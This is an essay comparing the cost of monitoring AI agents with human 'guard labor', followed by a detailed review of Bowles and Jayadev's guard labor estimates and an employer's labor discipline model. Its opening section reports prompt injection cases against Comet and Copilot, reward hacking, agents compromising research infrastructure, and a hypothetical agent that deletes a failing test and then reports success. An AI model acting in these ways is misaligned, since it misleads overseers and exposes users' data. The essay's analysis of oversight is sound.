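# The cost of monitoring untrusted AI agents compared with human guard labor

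## Why delegated work is checked, and how the cost is counted

Economists use the term "guard labor" for work that enforces claims and discipline instead of producing goods. It includes the work of supervisors, police, private guards, prison staff and soldiers, and economists estimate that it occupies a fifth to a quarter of the US labor force. Firms that use AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, without approval of each step) now have a similar cost. They pay for monitoring software, people who review the agents' work, audits, and investigations when something goes wrong. The total is their oversight cost, which some authors call an oversight tax.

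Some people expect that trustworthy AI models would bring large productivity gains, because money now spent on checking work could go into production. Others expect firms to keep checking anyway. Which view is closer to the truth depends on what the checking is for and which costs are counted.

### Principals, agents and incomplete contracts

Economists call the party who delegates work the principal and the party who does it the agent. Examples include employers and employees, shareholders and managers, and voters and their representatives. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling showed that delegation has a cost whenever the two parties differ in their interests or in what they know. They divided this cost into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (restricting its own actions so that the principal will trust it), and a residual loss, which is the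 value still lost because the agent decides differently than the principal would have.

Employers need to check work mostly because employment contracts are what economists call incomplete, meaning they do not specify everything the employer wants in a form that a court could enforce cheaply. An office cleaner's contract can give the rooms, the hours and the wage, but it cannot usefully define a properly cleaned floor, and even if it did, nobody would go to court over a dusty baseboard. Effort and care are much of what the employer is buying, and because the contract cannot secure them, she looks at the floor herself or pays someone else to look.

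*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal–agent problem. In the idealized model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can design a contract that gets good work out of an agent with quite different goals. And an agent with exactly the principal's goals can still do something she does not want, because the two know different things. This also applies to AI, where people often discuss only misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its principal wants.

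A principal may lack knowledge of the agent or of its conduct. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the standard terms "adverse selection" for when the agent hides information and "moral hazard" for when it masks its actions. Employers address adverse selection with interviews and references, and moral hazard with supervision. For firms that use AI, the rough equivalents are audits before release and monitoring afterward.

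### When the agent is a machine

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent by its tools, which let it run code, call outside services or message other agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, though only 17.3% of OpenAI's active business-account users had used it in the previous four weeks. Most unattended stretches are short. In early 2026 the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI estimated its agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks worth two to four hours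 of human work, double the figure for March.

Developers training an AI agent face much the same difficulty as an employer writing a contract. They first train a model to predict the next word of a text, then adjust it, in part by rewarding some behavior over other behavior. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare that reward to an incomplete contract. The designer cannot put everything she wants into it, so although the agents certainly optimize something, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". A user's instructions also leave things out. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a manager tells an agent to resolve customer tickets quickly, and the agent closes them without resolving them.

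Hadfield and Koh also give a good reason to expect AI agents to need less checking than people. Most people dislike work, but developers can, at least ostensibly, design an agent's reward so that it does not shirk, which would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary. This may well be right about shirking. But the designer could not specify that same reward completely, and delegated work can go wrong in other ways, as when an agent works tirelessly but closes the wrong tickets.

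An employer can also rely on the threat of dismissal, which the user of an AI agent may not be able to do. A worker who values her job takes care partly because she could lose it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats a machine's response to incentives as something to measure rather than assume, because a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy, the learned rule by which it picks its actions, can act on it. A firm's threat to switch to a rival model makes its current one more careful only if the model's behavior responds to such threats. If it doesn't, the firm is left with monitoring, which in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* means people reviewing what the agent does, and bonding, which for a machine means built-in limits on what it can do.

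### Three reasons for checking

An untrusted agent is one whose work its principal cannot accept without checking. It need not be malicious, and often it just makes mistakes. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine and told it to stock what employees wanted and make a profit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that Claude noticed the demand for specialty drinks and found suppliers, but it also kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money.

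An agent may also pursue something other than its instructions. Training rewards what developers can measure, and a model can learn to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The evaluation group METR reviewed long test runs that its automatic scoring had counted as successes. On tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of those successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

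Outsiders can also misdirect an agent, even one with excellent skills and the right aims. An agent has to read web pages, emails and files to do its job, and because its instructions are also text, it can end up treating a stranger's text as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a web page whose hidden text directed Comet, Perplexity's agent, to a user's banking site to extract the login details. It also describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker use an email to order the agent to send out a user's sensitive files. The principal may never see the text that misdirected the agent.

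How distinct are these reasons in practice? Suppose a firm asks a coding agent to fix a bug and get the automated tests to pass. One test keeps failing. The agent deletes it, the remaining tests pass, and the agent reports that the job is finished.

The agent may have removed the test because it thought the test was left over from a feature that no longer exists, a mistake a junior programmer could also make. Or, because training rewarded it for passing tests, it may have learned to get tests to pass by any means. In that case it didn't misunderstand the test, but was trying to get a passing result rather than the working software the firm wanted. It may also have read a bug report in which a stranger had planted an instruction to remove the test, because the test protects a login check that the stranger wants to get around.

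In all of these cases, the same few lines of code are missing, and the same rule catches the change by sending every deleted test to a programmer, who reviews the deletion and restores the test. She doesn't need to know why the agent deleted it, but the cause affects what the firm does next. If the agent made a mistake, restoring the test more or less ends the matter. If training gave the agent the wrong aim, the firm has reason to review the agent's other work, especially work that nobody was watching. If a stranger planted the instruction, someone has to find the bug report, search for others like it and perhaps change passwords.

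This makes the cost hard to divide by cause. A firm that spends $90,000 a year on reviewing code cannot assign $30,000 to each of the three causes, because it would want the rule about deleted tests even if only one of them applied. Better-aligned models would make one cause rarer, but they would save money only if the firm could then review less while still guarding against mistakes and outsiders.

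The categories also overlap in some cases. An agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's bug report has also made a mistake by trusting the report. Claude showed both bad judgment and susceptibility to outside manipulation when it gave steep discounts at the vending machine to employees who prompted it for them.

### What belongs in the total

Oversight has six main costs: machine monitoring, human checking, audits before release, investigations, delay and false alarms, and work that a firm never delegates. Some are easy to find in a firm's accounts, but others barely appear there.

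Machine monitoring uses software, usually another AI model, to read the agent's actions and flag some of them. It also includes keeping the records. Srikumar and Nguyen imagine a bank whose agents sign up new clients, verifying identities and pulling credit histories. They argue that if the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool use, storing and processing the logs becomes impractically expensive, even before any software checks them for trouble. Detection adds a further cost, which fell from 23% of computing cost to about 1% across successive versions of one Anthropic safeguard.

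Human checking is the time people spend reviewing, approving or correcting an agent's work. It is easy to overcount because people are also involved in other ways. Anthropic found some sign of human involvement in 73% of nearly a million tool calls (single actions by an agent), but not all of that was checking. In a sample of 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive, and 5% changed the requirements midway. People would change requirements even if the agent were perfectly trustworthy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions presumably caught errors and others steered the research, and only time spent on the first kind counts as checking.

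Some checking happens before an agent does any work. The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, modeled on product-safety law, for high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed this requirement to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this approach suits agents, because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is on the market. If they are right, assessments will add to monitoring and replace little of it. A developer who pays for an assessment will try to recover the money through the price of the model, so adding the cost of the assessment to that price may count it twice.

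Investigations are irregular and can be large. In March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. After an event like that, investigators have to work out what leaked and why. EconoTimes reports that the workweeks spent on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77% between January and September 2026. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff moving from other work, and the aftermath of a security incident in July, so investigation accounts for some unknown part of the increase.

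That July also gives an example of delay. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training and restored it under tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Such a restriction costs less than the rent on the computers it frees, because they do not stay idle. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power going to Astra-class training fell a further 59.2% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. The company lost the difference in value between the work it had planned and the work it did instead, and nobody has published that figure.

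Each false alarm causes a small delay. Anthropic tuned the misuse detectors on its Claude Fable 5 model conservatively, and its *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* warns that they will sometimes catch harmless requests, which a different model then handles. Those detectors look for misuse by users, but a monitor that watches the agent also raises false alarms. The reviewer's time is already counted under human checking, so only the cost of the delayed work belongs on this line.

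The remaining line covers work that a firm keeps from agents because checking it would cost too much, and it does not appear on any invoice. Anthropic sees signs of it in what it calls a deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the comparison is loose, because METR's figure measures how long a person would need and the other measures how long the agent ran. Firms also hold back for reasons that have little to do with trust. Johnston and colleagues think that adoption depends on access to the relevant files, management's expectations, workers' skills and whether a review process exists. Only the review process clearly counts as oversight,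 and I would treat any dollar figure for undelegated work as a guess.

Harm from a bad action that gets past every check counts as part of Jensen and Meckling's residual loss, not as oversight cost, though the two are linked. A firm that gives its agent wider permissions reviews less and spends less on monitoring, but more actions can then go wrong. A low oversight cost may therefore mean that the agent is reliable or that the firm is accepting more risk.

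### Overhead and share

Two ratios make these sums comparable. Overhead is oversight cost divided by the cost of the work. Share is oversight cost divided by the total cost of work and oversight.

Suppose that one run of an agent costs $1.00 and machine monitoring adds $0.05. The monitor sends 2% of runs to a person, at $5 for each review, which averages out at $0.10 per run. Oversight then costs $0.15. Overhead is 0.15 / 1.00, or 15%, and the share is 0.15 / 1.15, or 13%. More generally, if a run costs *w*, monitoring costs *m*, and a person reviews a fraction *p* of runs at a price of *h* each:

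overhead = (*m* + *p* × *h*) / *w*

share = (*m* + *p* × *h*) / (*w* + *m* + *p* × *h*) = overhead / (1 + overhead)

In the example, people review one run in fifty, but their reviews account for two thirds of the oversight cost. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Case | Work | Machine monitoring | Human checking | Overhead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.00 | $0.05 | $0.10 | 15% | 13% |
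| People review 10% of runs | $1.00 | $0.05 | $0.50 | 55% | 35% |
| The run itself costs half as much | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.10 | 30% | 23% |

In the bottom row, the firm does the same amount of checking at the same cost as before, but overhead doubles because the work itself became cheaper. The price of machine work can fall faster than reviewers' wages, so rising overhead is weak evidence that agents have become less trustworthy.

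Confusing the two ratios can also mislead. The guard labor estimates are shares, since the guards are counted in the labor force. A share of a fifth to a quarter corresponds to an overhead of 25% to 33%, and that is the range to compare with the 15% in the example.

The example leaves out fixed costs, such as audits, which add less to each run when a firm spreads them over more runs. A $20,000 audit spread over 200,000 runs adds $0.10 to each and raises overhead from 15% to 25%. Over 20,000 runs, the same audit adds $1 to each and raises overhead to 115%. The cost of finding each problem also depends on the monitor's accuracy. Per thousand runs, the firm in the example pays $50 for monitoring and $100 for 20 reviews. If two of the 20 flags are real problems, it has paid $75 for each problem found.

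### Alignment tax and ordinary security

Safety training can make a model somewhat worse at other tasks, a loss researchers often call the alignment tax. Users bear that loss whether or not anyone monitors the model. Oversight cost is the added cost of checking the model's work when someone uses it. A developer who accepts slightly lower performance may get a model that needs fewer reviewers, so one can rise as the other falls. A paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, named the price of safeguards around an untrusted model the "control tax", which is much closer to oversight cost than to the alignment tax.

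Ordinary IT security is harder to separate from oversight costs. A bank with no AI agents still pays for passwords, firewalls and analysts who read alerts. A workable test is whether the bank would keep paying for something if it could trust its agents. It would keep the firewall but might drop the sealed-off environment it built to keep a coding agent away from customer data, so that environment counts as an oversight cost.

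The test is hard to apply to prompt injection, because the attacker is an ordinary security threat who comes in through the agent. The same people often handle both security threats and problems with agents. Srikumar and Nguyen describe security analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and cite a burnout rate of 71%. A firm that passes its agents' alerts to that team adds to its oversight cost, even if it records the whole team under security.

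## How many people do guard labor

Estimates of guard labor depend on which jobs count, because many jobs combine guarding with other work. A firm faces the same difficulty when it decides which of its security analysts to count as a cost of its AI agents. *Guard Labor* (Bowles and Jayadev, 2004) gives the best-known estimate, 26.1% of the US labor force in 2002. The paper's data give about 4% if guard labor includes only police, guards, court and prison staff, and the military.

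### What the term covers

The idea of guard labor is older than the term. Adam Smith distinguished productive labor, which makes goods that people can keep or sell, from unproductive labor, in which he included the work of judges and soldiers. John Stuart Mill complained in 1848 that people spend much of their effort and talent "merely neutralizing one another", and thought government should keep this waste as small as possible. In 1905 Vilfredo Pareto divided human effort into producing goods and appropriating goods that others have produced. Bowles and Jayadev add a third category, the effort of preventing appropriation, so they count a night watchman as guard labor. They count a burglar only if he is in prison.

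One definition of guard labor begins with an imaginary economy in which owners hire workers to make a single product and supervisors to watch the workers. The government taxes profits to pay for police, prisons and an army. Only the workers' effort goes into the product, so all other adults count as guard labor, except the owners and people raising children. Supervisors, guards and soldiers are included because they impose penalties or help to impose them. Prisoners and the unemployed also count, because their situation gives everyone else a reason to obey the law and work hard.

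The count includes the unemployed, even though they guard nobody. The reasoning is that dismissal frightens people only if another job is hard to find, so an economy that relies on the threat of dismissal needs some unemployment.

Guard labor can be necessary and still be "unproductive". A warehouse guard adds nothing to the goods, but without her they might be stolen. Calling her work unproductive implies that she could be making something instead if people needed less guarding. Bowles and Jayadev compare guard labor to depreciation. Economists subtract the cost of replacing worn-out machines when they calculate a country's net income, and the cost of keeping its institutions running might deserve the same treatment. The subtraction would be large, since by Bowles and Jayadev's count roughly one US employee in five does guard labor, while depreciation of capital equals about a tenth of gross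 domestic product.

### How Bowles and Jayadev counted

Supervisors are the largest group of employed guards and the hardest to identify. Following earlier work by the economist David Gordon, Bowles and Jayadev identified them using the Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1991), which describes more than a thousand jobs. Its codes record whether a job deals mainly with people, data or things, and what the worker does with them. Bowles and Jayadev selected the jobs that deal mainly with people in a supervisory role. In 1979 these jobs made up 11.7% of the labor force.

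A job code describes a typical holder of the job, and real jobs vary. As a check, they turned to survey data for 1980 from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in which workers reported their own authority:

| What workers reported | Share of the labor force |
|---|---|
| Direct the tasks, tools or pace of more than one subordinate | 19.7% |
| Can affect the pay, promotion or dismissal of more than one subordinate | 15.4% |
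| Can impose such sanctions without anyone's approval | 12.4% |
| Both direct tasks and can sanction | 10.6% |

The census category of managers and administrators came to 11.2%. Bowles and Jayadev point out that this figure, like the 12.4% and the 10.6%, is close to their 11.7%.

The agreement is good evidence of the group's size but weaker evidence of who belongs to it. In the same surveys, 93% of foremen and 85% of managers reported supervisory authority, as did more than half of professionals and technicians and two fifths of craft workers. The census category therefore misses many people who supervise and includes some managers who don't. Its total is close to right partly because these errors offset each other.

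The total also depends on which survey question is used to identify supervisors. Supervisors count as guard labor because they can impose penalties, so it is reasonable to count the 15.4% who can affect someone's pay or job. This would raise the 1979 total from 23.4% of the labor force to about 27%. Counting the 19.7% who direct tasks would raise it to about 31%.

Bowles and Jayadev counted police, private guards, and court and prison staff as guards. Their military count included civilian employees of the Department of Defense and workers who make military equipment, and their unemployment count included an estimate of people who had given up looking for work. They measured guard labor at peaks of the business cycle so that a recession would not look like a rise in guarding, and for 2002 they used the unemployment rate from 2000. To avoid double counting, they counted someone who supervised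 prison guards only as a supervisor.

### The US since 1890

All figures in this table are percentages of the labor force.

| Year | Supervisors | Guards, military and prisoners | Unemployed | Total | Total without the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 1929 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 1948 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 18.9 | 14.2 |
| 1966 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 20.9 | 16.4 |
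| 1979 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 23.4 | 16.7 |
| 1989 | 13.2 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 24.9 | 18.6 |
| 2002 | 15.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 26.1 | 21.3 |

In 2002 guards made up 2.2% of the labor force, and 47% of them worked for private employers. The military and prisoners together added 3.3%. One group was 1.5% and the other 1.8%, but it is not certain which was which. Bowles and Jayadev write that the military had fallen to 1.5%, which would make prisoners 1.8%. But the Economic Policy Institute's *The carceral state and the labor market* reports 732 inmates per 100,000 residents that year. The labor force was about half the population, so prisoners would have equaled about 1.5% of it.

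Bowles and Jayadev have said that guard labor increased fourfold after 1890, and the totals do rise that much. But 12 of the 20 percentage points of that increase come between 1929 and 1948, mostly from supervisors, whose share rises from 1.4% to 9.8%. For the years before the Second World War, they used the census category instead of the job dictionary. They report that the two sources agree closely in other years. Still, it seems much more likely that the prewar census category left out most supervisors than that supervisors' share grew sevenfold in nineteen years.

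The figures for 1948 to 1989 are safer to compare because the method for counting supervisors stayed the same. In those years guard labor's total share rose from 18.9% to 24.9%, and supervisors' share rose from 9.8% to 13.2%. The 2002 figure uses the census category again, so part of the increase after 1989 may also come from the change of source.

The military's share of the labor force fell after peaking at 5.4% in 1966. Growth in guard labor since then has come mainly from supervisors, with smaller contributions from guards and prisoners.

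### More recent figures

Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, estimate that guard labor employed a higher share of the labor force, 19.5% in 1950 and 29.4% in 2017. They define guard labor as occupations devoted to "labor extraction", meaning getting work out of employees.

This definition counts people by occupation, so it is best compared with Bowles and Jayadev's count without prisoners and the unemployed, which rose from about 14% in 1948 to just under 20% in 2002. Both series grew by about 0.6% a year. At that rate, Bowles and Jayadev's count would have reached between 21% and 22% by 2017, still about eight points below Petach and Wilson's figure. Most of that gap must come from which occupations each pair of economists includes.

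Official statistics cover only parts of guard labor, and their counts of managers, the largest part, differ. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*, which is based on a survey of households, reports that the US had 21.2 million managers in the third quarter of 2026, or 13.0% of employed people. Another 3.2 million people, or 2.0%, worked in protective service, which includes police and security guards. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which is based on a survey of employers, reports only 11.1 million managers in May 2025, or 7.2% of jobs.

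One reason for the gap is that the employer survey leaves out the self-employed and the owners of unincorporated businesses. The household survey also defines managers broadly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* lists 1.8 million chief executives, 820,000 farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers, and 5.6 million "managers, all other". Many of these people presumably supervise few others or nobody. Neither survey's management category includes the 812,210 first-line supervisors of construction and extraction workers, who do supervise others. The choice of survey changes the estimate by about ten million people, three times the number who work in all of protective service.

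Public employers in the United States had 663,800 police and sheriff's patrol officers in May 2025. Private security guards are more numerous, at about 1.24 million in May 2024, according to *Security Guards salary*, a page that reproduces official data. *The Labor-Market Impacts of a Major Merger* (Arnold, 2025) reports that the largest security guard company is the country's third-largest employer. Even so, security guards hold less than 1% of jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects little or no change in the combined number of security guards and casino surveillance officers between 2024 and 2034.

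Counting people also understates the cost of supervision. Managers in the employer survey earned an average of $145,260 a year, compared with $69,770 for all workers. If every job were full-time, managers would hold 7.2% of jobs and earn about 15% of wages. Security guards earn less than average, so their share of wages is smaller than their share of jobs. A firm comparing the cost of supervisors with the price of monitoring software would want the figure in wages, but the published estimates of guard labor give only the number of workers.

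### Other countries

For other advanced economies, Bowles and Jayadev had no usable data on police and private guards, so they left both out of the comparison. They counted supervisors using an international category of legislators, senior officials and managers. On this narrower measure, guard labor's share of the labor force was lowest in Switzerland, at about a tenth, and highest in Greece. It was more than a fifth in Britain and the United States.

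Countries can reach similar totals in different ways. Greece and Spain each had more than twice the US unemployment rate, while supervisors made up about a 50% larger share of the labor force in the US. Sweden had the smallest share of supervisors, at 4.4% of the labor force, about a third of the US figure. Job titles alone probably do not explain the gap between Sweden and the US, because ordinary workers also reported different duties. In Wright's surveys, 39.2% of US craft workers had supervisory authority, compared with 9.7% in Sweden.

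The mix of industries does not fully explain the differences between countries either. Bowles and Jayadev used surveys of manufacturing firms in five African countries and found that, after adjusting for industry, Zambian firms had two and a half times as many supervisors per employee as Ghanaian firms.

Measured guard labor may differ between countries partly because ordinary people do more of the guarding in some of them. Bowles and Jayadev suggest that people in Switzerland may rely more on one another to enforce rules. When a party is too loud at night, an American is more likely to call the police than to call the neighbor hosting it. Complaining to a neighbor also takes time and effort, but employment statistics do not count it. Low measured guard labor may therefore mean that a country's people need less guarding or that they do more of it unpaid.

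Guard labor is more common where incomes are more unequal. Across only eight countries, its correlation with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Adding the other advanced economies reportedly does not change the basic result. Petach and Wilson found the same pattern inside the United States across commuting zones, the areas within which people live and travel to work. Guard labor was also more common where fewer workers belonged to unions. In *Estimating Guard Labor*, Jayadev found more of it in countries where political institutions had less legitimacy.

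None of this evidence shows that inequality causes guard labor, and Bowles and Jayadev describe the patterns they found as enough "to suggest questions, not answers". An unequal society may need more supervisors and police because more people resent the rules. But employing more managers may also make a country more unequal, since they earn about twice the average wage. Petach and Wilson report some evidence for this, finding that more supervisors in an area lowered everyone else's wages.

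### How much depends on the definition

Adding one group at a time to the 2002 figures gives very different answers to the question of how many people do guard labor.

| Who counts | Share of the US labor force, 2002 |
|---|---|
| Private guards only | 1% |
| Add police, court and prison staff | 2.2% |
| Add the military | about 4% |
| Add supervisors | just under 20% |
| Add prisoners | 21.3% |
| Add the unemployed | 26.1% |

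Supervisors make up 60% of the full guard labor total, although writers often illustrate guard labor with police and security guards. Without supervisors, the total falls to about 10% of the labor force, and nearly half of that is unemployed people.

The estimate depends heavily on how supervisors spend their time. Bowles and Jayadev accept that foremen solve technical problems and coordinate work, which is production by their own definition, but they count all of every supervisor's time as guard labor. For every tenth of that time that goes into production, the 2002 total should fall by about 1.6 percentage points. If half went into production, guard labor would be 18% of the labor force instead of 26%.

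Nobody has measured how much of supervisors' work is teaching rather than guarding, but Bowles and Jayadev give a reason to think the share is substantial in rich countries. Countries with incomes above $10,000 per person had on average 20% more supervisors than unemployed people, while poorer countries had half as many supervisors as unemployed people. Bowles and Jayadev suggest this may be because skilled work needs more training and problem-solving, which supervisors provide. If so, some of the work counted as guard labor in the US figure is teaching.

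Teachers teach reading and arithmetic, but also punctuality and respect for rules, which later saves employers and police some work. Bowles and Jayadev recognize this but do not count teachers as guard labor. About 9.7 million people worked or sought work in education, training and library occupations in 2025. Counting a tenth of their time as guard labor would raise its share of the labor force by 0.6 percentage points.

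Lawyers are harder to classify. Bowles and Jayadev count court employees as guard labor but do not list lawyers in private practice. A lawyer who sues to collect a debt is plainly enforcing a claim, but one who drafts a contract clear enough to prevent a lawsuit may be reducing how much guarding other people have to do.

Much the same is true of other office workers who check things. In 2025 the US labor force included 1.2 million lawyers, 1.8 million accountants and auditors, 317,000 compliance officers and 266,000 information security analysts. Together they slightly outnumber everyone in protective service. Some of their work is clearly guarding, but much of it is not, since many accountants only prepare accounts. The guard labor estimates are therefore an imperfect match for the cost of overseeing AI agents, which includes audits and the security work that agents make necessary.

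Making locks is productive work in the ordinary sense, since customers buy locks, but a lock's only use is to keep people out. Bowles and Jayadev wanted to include makers of locks, security systems and privately owned guns in their count of guard labor, but lacked the data. They did include makers of military equipment, a distinction that comes from the available statistics and has no basis in the theory. Their count also leaves out workers who make monitoring devices, so if a firm replaces a supervisor with a camera, measured guard labor falls even though the firm is still paying to watch its employees.

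Quartz, a news site, reported a narrower version of Bowles and Jayadev's estimate that put guard labor at 5.2 million people in 2011, or a little over 3% of the labor force, including the armed forces and weapons makers. Quartz objected that the estimate relied on the official category of protective service, which also includes firefighters and animal-control officers. The objection is fair but does not change the number much, because firefighters, their supervisors and fire inspectors made up only about 13% of the category in 2025. Quartz also suggested that some of the growth in these jobs reflects wealth more than inequality, because a country where more people can afford to gamble needs more casino surveillance.

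### Does supervision produce anything?

The economist Arnold Kling made a more basic objection on the economics website Econlib (2007). As Kling understood the theory, supervisors only help employers take what workers produce. In that case supervision would not increase output, and any firm without supervisors could save their pay and outperform its competitors. Kling also argued that an employee whose boss does nothing but steal their output ought to quit, and could go into business for themselves.

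This argument is weak because Bowles and Jayadev think supervision does affect output. In their model, workers choose how hard to work, and work harder when watched. A firm that dismissed its supervisors would get less effort for the same wages, so profit-seeking firms keep them.

Suppose ten workers each make eight chairs a day when nobody watches them and ten when a supervisor does. With the supervisor, the firm makes 100 chairs a day. If the supervisor made chairs too and nobody watched anyone, the eleven of them would make 88, so the firm makes more with him supervising. But if all eleven worked at full effort unwatched, they would make 110. Kling is right that supervision adds output compared with leaving the same people unsupervised. Bowles and Jayadev are interested in the ten chairs the firm loses because it needs a supervisor.

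Kling's point about self-employment has some support in Bowles and Jayadev's own paper, which describes US trucking in the 1980s. Company drivers liked to drive faster than was economical and take longer breaks. Drivers who owned their trucks paid for their own fuel and repairs, so they had good reason to slow down. On runs where the conflict between company drivers and their employers was strongest, owner-drivers competed successfully with company fleets. Then the companies installed trip recorders, which logged speed and idle time. Drivers in trucks with recorders slowed down, and owner-drivers lost a significant part of their market share.

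People sometimes avoid supervision by working for themselves, and cheaper monitoring can bring them back under it. But a driver who wants to work for himself must first be able to buy a truck. Bowles and Jayadev argue that conflicts over effort are worse where many people lack the assets to work for themselves, and quitting does little to help those people.

Kling prefers the view of the economic historian Douglass North, who estimated that half of US output consists of "transaction processing". North thought that supervisors and others in this sector add value, because they make property rights work and so allow more efficient production. His figure measures output instead of workers and covers a different set of activities, so it is not an alternative estimate of guard labor. Bowles and Jayadev note that transaction processing and guard labor do not correspond exactly. An employer who pays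 more than the going rate so that workers will fear losing their jobs may be paying a transaction cost without hiring any guards.

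## How an employer chooses between pay and supervision

An employer who wants careful work can pay enough that workers would hate to lose their jobs, and she can hire supervisors to watch them. Most employers do some of each. Bowles and Jayadev use a labor discipline model to explain how employers divide their spending between the two. The model describes human workers, and some of its terms have no clear equivalent for an AI agent, which earns no wage and has no other job to go to.

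### The worker's choice

In the model, the employer announces a wage and a level of monitoring, and the worker then decides how hard to work. She dislikes effort, but the less she makes, the more likely the employer is to dismiss her. She works harder up to the point where

marginal cost of effort = fall in the risk of dismissal × (*v* − *z*)

The marginal cost is how much the worker dislikes making slightly more effort, and the fall in risk is how much that effort lowers her chance of dismissal. Keeping the job is worth *v* to her. Her fallback, *z*, is the value of what she could expect after a dismissal, including the time out of work. The employment rent, *v* − *z*, is what she would lose if dismissed.

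Monitoring affects a worker's effort only if she would lose something by being dismissed. Suppose that losing her job would cost a warehouse worker $20,000, and that double-checking labels would lower her risk of dismissal by two percentage points. Double-checking is then worth $400 to her, and she does it if the effort bothers her less than losing $400 would. If she could immediately find an equally good job, double-checking would be worth nothing to her, however closely a supervisor watched.

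Bowles and several co-authors found that in the US, strikes were rarer and productivity grew faster when dismissal cost workers more. This fits the model, but the comparison is between periods in one country, and much else changed over those few decades.

### The employer's choice

The employer wants as much effort as possible for each dollar she spends, counting both the wage *w* and the monitoring *m*. If the last dollar spent on supervision raised effort more than the last dollar of wages, she would move money from wages to supervision. She also keeps spending as long as another dollar buys more effort than her average dollar does. At the best combination, therefore, an extra dollar on either raises effort by the same amount, and that amount equals the average:

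*e_w* = *e* / (*w* + *m*) = *e_m*

Here *e* is effort, and *e_w* and *e_m* are the increases in effort from slightly more pay and slightly more monitoring.

To get numbers out of this, suppose that effort follows the formula

*e* = (*w* − *z*)^*a* × *m*^*b*

where *z* is now the wage the worker could fall back on, and *a* and *b* are how strongly effort responds to the rent and to monitoring. The employer's two conditions become

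*w* − *z* = *a* × (*w* + *m*)

*m* = *b* × (*w* + *m*)

Adding them gives a total outlay of *z* / (1 − *a* − *b*). With *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.2 and *z* = 1, the outlay is 2, of which 1.6 is the wage and 0.4 is monitoring. If one unit is $20 an hour, the worker could earn $20 elsewhere, her employer pays her $32, and watching her costs $8. Other combinations buy less effort for the money:

| Wage | Monitoring | Total | Effort | Effort per unit spent |
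|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.714 | 0.357 |
| 1.40 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.686 | 0.343 |
| 1.80 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.678 | 0.339 |
| 1.44 | 0.36 | 1.80 | 0.637 | 0.354 |
| 1.76 | 0.44 | 2.20 | 0.782 | 0.355 |

Monitoring takes 20% of the best outlay, which is the value of *b*. This is no accident of the numbers. Multiplying both sides of the employer's condition for monitoring by *m* / *e* gives

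*m* × *e_m* / *e* = *m* / (*w* + *m*)

The left side is the percentage by which effort rises when monitoring rises by 1%, and the right side is monitoring's share of the outlay. The two are equal at the best combination for any smooth effort formula. The 20% is an invented figure, so its closeness to the guard labor estimates isn't evidence for them.

Neither the worker's fallback nor the price of monitoring affects the share in this example. A better fallback raises spending on wages and monitoring in the same proportion. If monitoring became half as expensive, the employer would still spend 0.4 on it, buy twice as much, and get about 15% more effort. That depends on *b* staying constant. In a firm that already sees nearly everything, more monitoring would probably add less and the share would fall.

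### Unemployment as discipline

A firm can make its workers value their jobs by paying more than other firms, but it loses this advantage if the others match its pay. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) worked out what happens when every firm tries to pay more than the rest. Wages rise everywhere, firms hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly again. The unemployed would work for less, but employers turn them down because lower pay would give them too little reason to work hard.

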